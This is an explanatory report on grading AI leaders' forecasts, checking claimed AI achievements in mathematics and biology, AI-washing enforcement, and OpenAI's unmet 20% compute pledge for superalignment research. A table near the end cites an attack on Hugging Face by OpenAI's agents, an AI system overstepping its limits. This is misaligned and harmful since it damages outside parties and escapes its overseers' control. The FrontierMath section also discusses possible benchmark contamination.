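On November 25, 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg has described minimal artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can.

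If Minimal AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, Legg will not have been simply wrong, because he gave that outcome a 35% chance. Forecasters grade such statements with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no event, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. If Minimal AGI arrives in time, Legg scores (0.65 − 1)², or about 0.12. If it doesn't, he scores (0.65 − 0)², or about 0.42. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so Legg will do better than that in the first case and worse in the second.

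Squaring the difference penalizes overconfidence. A forecaster who said 95% would score almost 0 if the event happened but 0.90 if it did not. Squaring also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Suppose Legg believes 65% but says 90% to attract attention. He should then expect an average score of 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.81 = 0.29. If he says 65%, he should expect about 0.23, the lowest expected score he can get.

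One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events that a good forecaster rates 65% likely will often not happen. An average over dozens of forecasts is much more informative, but company leaders rarely give enough probabilities to calculate one. Outsiders can sometimes infer the missing probabilities. Redwood read Amodei's "three to six months" as giving about a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of code within six months. Amodei's Brier score is 0.42 on that reading, if the code counted is what was merged at Anthropic.

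### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast needs a date and a definition of the ability before anyone can say whether it came true. It also needs a probability so that people can judge how confident the forecaster was. Someone other than the forecaster should make these judgments.

| Forecast | Date | Definition | Probability | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, code | June to September 2025 | None for "the code" | None | None named |
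| Altman, research intern | September 2026 | Broad, in OpenAI's 2026 announcement | "Plausible" | OpenAI |
| Altman, AI researcher | March 2028 | Unsettled | "Plausible" | None named |
| Legg, Minimal AGI | End of 2027 | Broad | 65%, provisional | None named |

Forecast dates for AGI depend most on how AGI is defined. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) criticized the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, for predicting "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The expert panel LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times what a human costs, and its median date was 2050. Legg's date and the panel's are more than 20 years apart, but both could be right, because Legg's definition only requires AI to match an ordinary person, which is much easier than meeting the panel's definition.

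Benaich grades his own predictions a year later, which few company leaders do. He requires every condition in a prediction to be met, and he counted two of his previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Outside judges have weaknesses too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has settled five forecasts and lists four as missed, including Amodei's forecast about code. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most.

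### Missed timelines in court

American courts have dealt with missed technology dates most directly in lawsuits over Tesla's self-driving cars. In October 2016 Tesla announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said one would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor safety.

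In *Lamontagne v. Tesla*, filed in 2023, shareholders alleged that Musk and the company had exaggerated how safe and capable the technology was and how soon it would be ready. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the federal district court in San Francisco dismissed the suit in September 2024 but allowed the shareholders to amend it. She held that the safe harbor protected statements about Tesla's plans and timelines, and that the shareholders had not alleged enough facts to support their claims about the other statements.

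Her ruling on timelines followed an appeals decision about a different Tesla deadline. In 2017 Tesla said it was "on track" to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, and it missed the target badly. Shareholders argued that "on track" described the present and so fell outside the safe harbor. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal of their suit. The court reasoned that a company that says it is on track is only restating its goal, and that investors need to point to a concrete claim about a specific present or past fact. A false statement that a particular assembly line was already running would probably have qualified.

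Tesla's customers have done better. Thomas LoSavio, a retired lawyer, paid $8,000 extra in 2017 for driver assistance features that he expected would make his car drive itself. Tesla responded that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud". In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the same district court, let LoSavio pursue fraud and negligence claims over two statements, that the cars already had the necessary hardware and that one would drive across the country within about a year. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla would need to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought the self-driving package, which made the hardware claim harder to defend. In August 2025 Lin allowed two groups of California buyers to sue together over the two statements, but she did not decide whether Tesla had misled anyone.

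The customers could sue over a forecast because the statutory safe harbor applies only to securities suits, and because they had paid for a product partly because of the forecast. Few people could say they had bought something because of Amodei's forecast about code. His later remark that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic carried more legal risk because it was a claim about the present. But he qualified it moments later, and an investor in a private company would have struggled to prove that they relied on it.

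### Whether a wrong forecast should cost anything

Heavier penalties would probably lead company leaders to say less about the future, and the public would lose useful information. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI researchers and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) had mostly underestimated it. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion of combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they predict something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18. Amodei's code forecast only just fits that range, based on the figures Anthropic gave investors. Governments that ignored the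 leaders and trusted the superforecasters would have been less prepared.

Critics answer that leaders have a financial reason to predict rapid progress and face no penalty for being wrong. A forecast that AI will soon do most programming makes a company that sells programming AI look more valuable, and the company can close a funding round before the forecast can be checked. Redwood's larger complaint was that Amodei would not plainly admit that his forecast had been wrong. It worried that Anthropic would do the same with its expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027, admitting the error late instead of revising the date during 2026. Anthropic also wants governments to trust its warnings about dangerous capabilities, so a reputation for hype would hurt it more than it would hurt most software companies.

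Musk kept announcing dates for self-driving cars while both Tesla suits were pending, which is some evidence against the fear that lawsuits will stop companies from making forecasts. But the safe harbor gave him unusual protection from shareholders, and a more cautious executive might have stopped.

Scoring forecasts would meet most of the critics' objection with little loss of candor. Redwood worried that its criticism might discourage leaders from making specific predictions, and promised to praise those who made meaningful short-term forecasts. It suggested that Anthropic publish the share of its code written by AI in a formal document that included the method, and Anthropic did much of this in June 2026. The company could do the same for forecasts by stating a probability and defining its terms in advance, and naming an outsider to grade the result. Courts would then need to punish only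 leaders who lie about the present or announce dates they do not believe.

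## Claims about what AI systems have achieved

A claim that an AI system has already solved a problem is easier to check than a forecast, because nobody has to wait. How well outsiders can check it depends on what evidence the company publishes. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive credited GPT-5 with solving mathematics problems that people had already solved, then deleted the post. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check, and withdrew three of them the next day.

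### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed problems throughout his career, often in papers that few people still read. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in early 2023 because he found it hard to track which had been solved, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* reported that his website listed 1,103 problems when OpenAI made its claim. "Open" on the site means only that Bloom does not know of a solution.

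Researchers at OpenAI had been using GPT-5 to search the mathematical literature for solutions that Bloom had missed. One of them, Mark Sellke, posted that the model had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote, "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems." eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* sets out the two posts. Sellke's wording was ambiguous but defensible. Weil changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", which was false because the solutions were already in the literature.

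Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found published papers he hadn't known about. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said OpenAI had fallen for its own hype. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts.

Some of the criticism also misstated what the model had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers off the internet and presented them as its own. By Bloom's account, the model had returned references, and Weil had presented them as its solutions. Finding a forgotten paper that uses different terminology is useful work, and OpenAI could have made a good announcement by describing it accurately.

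Weil's post was a statement of present fact, the kind the law treats most strictly, and OpenAI's employees were selling shares that month. But an investor would have had trouble showing that Weil meant to deceive anyone, since he appears to have misread a colleague's post, and Bloom corrected him publicly almost immediately. The problem was how OpenAI withdrew the claim, because deleting a post stops it from spreading but doesn't tell people who have already read it that it was wrong.

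### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI supplied more evidence for its claims as its models began to produce new mathematics. In February 2026 it published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI said at least five attempts were probably correct and one it had been confident about was wrong. In May, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI asked several outside mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Will Sawin, to verify a proof about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart, a question Erdős raised in 1946. This time OpenAI had made a real advance on an Erdős problem and had independent experts to confirm it.

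In August, OpenAI released ten more mathematical results, and some experts accused it of research misconduct over how it credited earlier work. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports both the accusation and the reply.

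On September 21 OpenAI announced that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems (OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). Most of the proofs were not yet public. OpenAI had approached some mathematicians about forming an advisory board, who instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members include Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. The members are unpaid, and in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) wrote that they had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public beyond obvious confidentiality requirements.

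AGMAI published its advice in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) after a survey of mathematicians drew more than 600 replies. OpenAI followed some of the advice when it posted the manuscripts a week later, on October 6.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Used an unreleased model, and said it was working to release it responsibly |
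| Provide computer-checkable proofs as far as possible | Provided proof code for about 45% of the papers |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Said it had given the model about 4,000 problems |
| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries, for a release covering 372 problems |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Published computing estimates, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result |
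| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Find and cite earlier papers with related ideas | Set up a procedure for citations, and promised better ones in future releases |

Most of the right-hand column comes from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The number of problems attempted is in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and the share with proof code is in the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

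The proof code matters most because it lets readers check a result without trusting OpenAI or its model. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI model writes out a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. If the code passes, readers only need to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. Someone still has to read the argument in the other 55%, or about 400 manuscripts.

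OpenAI withdrew three papers on October 7 because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof containing such an error would not pass a complete check in Lean. The three papers are 0.4% of the release, but that figure covers only errors found within a day, so it is a poor guide to how many remain in the unchecked papers.

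The number of attempts also helps readers interpret the results. OpenAI reported solutions or progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. A reader who saw only the figure of 372 might think the model could solve almost any open problem. Weil did not give the number of attempts in 2025.

OpenAI also handled the correction better than in 2025, when an outsider pointed out the mistake and the claim disappeared. A year later OpenAI announced the withdrawal in the repository, explained why, and identified the papers that depended on the faulty argument, so anyone who had started to build on them could find out what had gone wrong.

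Some mathematicians rejected the whole exercise. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship, and accused OpenAI of ignoring the central premise of the advisory group, AGMAI (AHM (2026)). OpenAI did go against the group's request to stop testing problems on closed models. But AGMAI wrote its other recommendations for companies that kept doing so, and OpenAI partly followed those. The association also denied that the release advances mathematics. That is hard to defend for theorems with complete proofs, unless progress means human understanding, as the association believes. The mathematicians advising OpenAI were milder, calling the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI maths release*).

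Without access to the model that wrote a proof, outsiders can check the proof but not how the model found it or how much help it had. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI's model received most of the problems in a single prompt, which leaves little room for hidden human guidance, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for this until they can use the model.

### Anthropic's CRISPR-like enzyme

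A dispute over a biological discovery came to center on how much help an AI system had received. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. The new system's function was still unknown.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic answered that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts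 and that its biology team could not see them, according to a *New York Times* story that The Irish Times ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

One of the two claims in dispute is priority, meaning who found the system first. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, and the Copenhagen team had not published, so Anthropic could be first in the literature even if Mestre's team knew about the system earlier. Two groups searching the same public databases could also have found it independently, which happens often in science and would fit everything both sides have said.

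The other claim is that Claude led the search. If a biologist at Anthropic told the agents which family of enzymes to examine and what an interesting pattern would look like, the agents did valuable work but made a smaller discovery than the announcement implied. The agents' instructions and activity logs would do much to settle this. They are comparable to the prompts and reasoning that AGMAI asked mathematics labs to publish.

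Anthropic's denial about transcripts would also be easier to assess if the company gave more detail. In 2025 it changed its consumer terms to allow training on chats from users who agreed. Whether that could have affected the Copenhagen team depends on the team's account type and settings, and on when Anthropic trained the model. Nothing public shows that the team's data reached the agents, and Mestre himself thought human guidance was the more likely explanation.

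### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Companies usually describe their models' abilities with scores on standard tests called benchmarks. Readers can't check a score the way they could check a proof, so they have to trust whoever wrote and ran the test.

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch kept the problems private so that models could not learn the answers in training. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. On the same day, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support.

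Few people noticed the note until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong pointed out that many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know OpenAI was paying for them. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said the group had made a mistake and should have insisted on being able to tell its contributors.

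OpenAI announced an impressive result for o3 without saying in the announcement that it had paid for the test and could read it. An investor or customer comparing o3 with a rival's model would want to know that. OpenAI's access does not show that it cheated, and Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score.

Epoch promised to tell contributors from the start who was funding a project and who would have access to the data. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If an OpenAI model does much better on the other problems than on these 50, OpenAI may have trained it on the others, deliberately or not. With only 50 problems set aside, the check is crude, because a model with a true success rate of 25% on both sets could easily score 13 points higher on one than on the other by luck.

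Epoch ran its own test when OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. Epoch suggested several innocent reasons why this was lower than the 25% from OpenAI's test in December: OpenAI may have let the model use more computing power, the set of problems had changed, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested. The 25% was probably a real result, but not for the model that customers received.

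### AI washing

Regulators say a company is "AI washing" when it overstates to investors or customers what its AI does. No special law prohibits this, so the SEC and federal prosecutors use the ordinary rules on securities fraud, and the FTC uses its power over deceptive claims.

Nate sold a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases on any website with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did this without human help except in unusual cases, and raised more than $42 million. Prosecutors in New York allege that the app automated effectively none of the purchases and that contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand. They charged him in April 2025 with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison, and the SEC sued him the same day. No verdict appears to have been reported.

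Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had presented another company's speech recognition as its own, and had said the system removed the need for human order-takers although people were helping with most orders. The SEC did not have to show that anyone at Presto meant to deceive, because part of the Securities Act covers negligence. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid no fine, partly because its finances were poor.

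| Company and regulator | What it claimed | What the regulator alleged or found | Penalty or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, SEC, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments | It had not used the data that way | $225,000 |
| Presto, SEC, January 2025 | Its own AI took drive-through orders without people | Early units ran on another company's AI, and people helped with most orders | Order to stop, no fine |
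| DoNotPay, FTC, February 2025 | It offered a "robot lawyer" that could replace a human one | It had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a lawyer | $193,000 and notices to customers |
| Nate's founder, Justice Department and SEC, April 2025 | AI completed purchases | People did | Criminal charges and an SEC suit |
| Workado, FTC, April 2025 | It could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy | 53% in an independent test, little better than a coin toss | Order to have evidence for such claims |
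| Air AI, FTC, August 2025 | Its AI could replace human sales staff and earn its buyers large sums | It often failed at basic tasks, and buyers lost money | Lawsuit |

The Workado case is the closest to a benchmark dispute because it depended on a percentage and a test. The FTC expects a company to have reliable evidence for a specific performance claim before making it. A frontier developer that advertised a test score to customers would have to meet the same standard.

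The FTC has also eased enforcement in some cases involving AI. In December 2025 it canceled its order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews, after the Trump administration told it to reconsider orders that might burden AI development. That case was about what a tool could be used for, so canceling the order doesn't suggest that the FTC now tolerates false claims about performance.

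### Why the defendants are not frontier developers

None of these defendants trained frontier models. Most were small companies that allegedly claimed an ability their product lacked, and investigators could use staffing records or a simple test to prove the ability was missing. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so if these products did not work, their makers could not hide it for long. Disputes about frontier models tend to be about degree, such as whether a result was new, how much people helped or how much computing power a score required. Those disputes are harder to turn into fraud charges.

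It also matters whether investors lost money, because people who lose money complain to regulators. Nate's investors lost nearly everything when it ran out of cash, while the shares held by early investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have risen enormously in value. Large investors can also test a model themselves before they invest, which weakens any later claim that they relied on a post or a chart.

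In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to live video and speech. Google confirmed that it had given the model still images and written prompts instead. In the YouTube description, Google disclosed only that it had shortened the delays and the answers. This resembles Presto's exaggeration, although Gemini could do the underlying tasks.

California has sued OpenAI over its statements about safety, not its claims about what its models can do. The 42 state attorneys general investigating the company have asked about its advertising, so they could still bring a case over those claims.

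Apple advertised a more capable version of its Siri assistant in 2024 to promote new iPhones, then postponed it in March 2025. Buyers sued, saying they had paid for features that did not exist, and shareholders sued in June 2025. Customers who choose a chatbot subscription because of an advertised ability that it lacks could make a similar argument to the buyers'.

Anthropic's listing makes shareholder suits more likely too. If one of its executives posted a claim like Weil's, the share price could jump and then fall when a mathematician corrected it, and people who bought in between would have a measurable loss. They would still have to prove scienter, meaning intent to deceive or recklessness. It would be strong evidence if a colleague had messaged the executive before the post to explain that the model had only found old papers.

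## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute to safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its compute to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Less than a year later it broke up the team leading that research, and people who knew the team's work said the team had never received close to that much. The pledge was more specific than most promises about AI safety, but nobody appears to have sued over it, and it is unclear who could.

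### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced that the company was setting aside "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for superintelligence alignment, which is research on getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what people intend. OpenAI said it had no way to control such a system and thought one could arrive within the decade. Its new Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up that system's work. "20% of compute is not a small amount," Leike wrote at the time, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

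The sentence is ambiguous in two places. "Secured to date" most naturally means the compute OpenAI had by July 2023, a fixed amount that would become a shrinking share of the company's total. But the South China Morning Post reported that the fifth would come from compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include everything the company would acquire by 2027. "Over the next four years" could mean 20% each year or a single 20% spread over the whole period.

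Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and its capacity then doubled every year. Over four years it would have 1,500 units in all.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
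| 20% of one year of that capacity, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same amount, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

The first reading requires 15 times as much compute as the last two. "Secured" could also cover chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If those chips added another 100 units a year, the totals in the last three rows would double.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team who said nobody ever told the team which of the last three readings applied. Under the last reading, OpenAI could give the research almost no compute until July 2026 and still meet the pledge by July 2027.

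OpenAI's computing capacity actually grew faster than in this example. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that it had risen from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Under the second reading, a fifth of the 2023 capacity would have been only about 2% of what OpenAI had in 2025.

### What the safety team received

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. The company disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It had an ordinary allocation, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. These people said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer,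 was among those who made the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

Nex AI News' *OpenAI created a team to control ‘superintelligent’ AI* (2024) also reports, citing a member of the team, that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, summarizing a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1% to 2%. Of the readings in the table, only the last would allow so small a share in the first year.

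Most of this evidence comes from unnamed people, and OpenAI has not published records that would confirm or refute it. Five sources told Kahn that the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Altman and then had to take him back, but one said the team had faced it from the start. The timing matters legally because a broken promise is fraud only if the speaker never meant to keep it. If the refusals began after the fight over Altman, OpenAI probably meant what it said in July and changed its priorities later.

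OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. It said at the time that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research groups, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model", but they focused on testing models under development rather than on superintelligence. On May 28 the company announced a new safety committee. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) connected the committee to employees' anger about the team.

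On August 1, 2024, after five senators had asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", as it had said in July 2023. He was right that the pledge was not limited to one team, since the original announcement said many teams would contribute. But in that announcement OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on making products such as ChatGPT safe. If ordinary product safety counts toward the 20%, the pledge is much easier to meet. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures under either definition.

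### Why a press statement is rarely a contract

A contract usually requires an offer, an acceptance, and something of value from each side. A company that announces its plans on a website is not offering anyone a deal, and its readers give nothing in return. The terms must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them, and the amount OpenAI pledged varies by a factor of 15 depending on how one reads its sentence.

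Public announcements sometimes create contracts. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball*, an English case of 1892, a company had advertised £100 for anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill did, and the court made the company pay. The company had specified what readers had to do and what they would receive. OpenAI invited researchers to apply for jobs in its announcement but did not otherwise ask the public to do anything.

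Researchers who gave up good jobs to join Superalignment because of the 20% pledge have the most plausible legal claim. They could argue promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets American courts enforce a clear promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. But a court would probably award lost pay at most, and would be very unlikely to order OpenAI to give a fifth of its compute to safety researchers.

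OpenAI's investors are poor enforcers too, because most of them would gain if the company used the compute for products instead. Members of the public have the strongest interest in the research, but they have no claim to enforce.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Charity law offers another way to enforce a promise, because a nonprofit with a public mission controlled OpenAI in 2023. If someone gives money for a particular charitable purpose, the recipient has to use it for that purpose. State attorneys general normally enforce this duty, and donors can only in limited circumstances.

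Elon Musk sued OpenAI as a donor. He cofounded it in 2015 and gave it $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or about $44 million, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk relied on OpenAI's founding documents and his correspondence with the other founders. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation stated that its technology would benefit the public, that it would seek to share the technology openly "when applicable", and that the corporation was not organized for private gain. In 2017, after Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit, Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

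Two claims by Musk against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The first, breach of charitable trust, was that they had diverted the charity from the purpose for which he gave it money. The second, unjust enrichment, was that they had unfairly profited from it. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. The Next Web reported that his lawyer told the jury Altman and Brockman "stole a charity", and that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, replied that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and sued only after founding a competitor. OpenAI also argued that his donations came without conditions.

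On May 18, after about two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided who was right about the founding promises. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed both claims as untimely, according to Fortune (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that, because of this finding, the jurors did not consider OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its employees for a rival business, or the claim against Microsoft.

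The time limit for suing was three years, and Musk filed his federal case in August 2024, so he needed to show that he had no good reason to know of the alleged wrong before August 2021. By then OpenAI had operated a for-profit subsidiary for two years and taken $1 billion from Microsoft.

Savitt called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", while Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff gave a one-word response, "appeal", according to Michigan Public (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reported that Musk dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, such as when a person learned something. No ruling on the appeal appears to have been reported by early December.

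A three-year limit on suing could also run out before OpenAI had broken the compute pledge. News reports in May 2024 revealed that the team was not getting its share, so the time to sue might end in May 2027. But if OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the fourth year, it would not have broken the pledge until July 2027. A donor would face a further obstacle, because OpenAI made the pledge long after Musk's gifts and no donation is known to have depended on it.

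### The 2025 agreement with California

State law gives California's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charities that hold assets in the state, so the office can oversee OpenAI without having donated to it. OpenAI needed to satisfy the office before reorganizing. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27, Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the reorganization if OpenAI met certain conditions. Bonta said he had won concessions ensuring that charitable assets would serve their purpose and that OpenAI would prioritize safety (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, reached a parallel settlement the next day, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*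 (2025).

Under the new structure, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a for-profit public benefit corporation that runs the business. On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it passes the company's own risk tests.

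This agreement is much easier to enforce than a blog post. OpenAI accepted the authority of the San Francisco Superior Court over any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta could also reconsider his consent if OpenAI gave his office materially false information during the review.

But the memorandum does not mention the 20% pledge or require any level of spending on safety research. One clause says it contains all the terms the two sides agreed on, so earlier conversations cannot add the pledge to it. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or a new mission for the company, but it does not have to notify anyone before cutting the safety researchers' compute. Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties, so a citizen who thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement can do little more than write to Bonta.

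### Critics' assessment after a year

An expert quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) expected the safety committee to have a "pretty active role". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, gave some evidence of this at the Musk trial. He testified that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had resisted.

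That testimony appears in a review of the agreement by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that includes the advocacy groups Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The coalition assessed 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on another eight, for lack of evidence either way. It found no definite breaches but called three commitments potentially noncompliant.

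| What OpenAI agreed to | What critics reported |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions | Potentially noncompliant, mainly because of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Compliant, given Kolter's testimony |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | Potentially noncompliant, with no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
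| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant, because several have business ties to OpenAI or the industry |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year | Met on September 9, 2026, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined |
| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No report by September, with the first due around late October |

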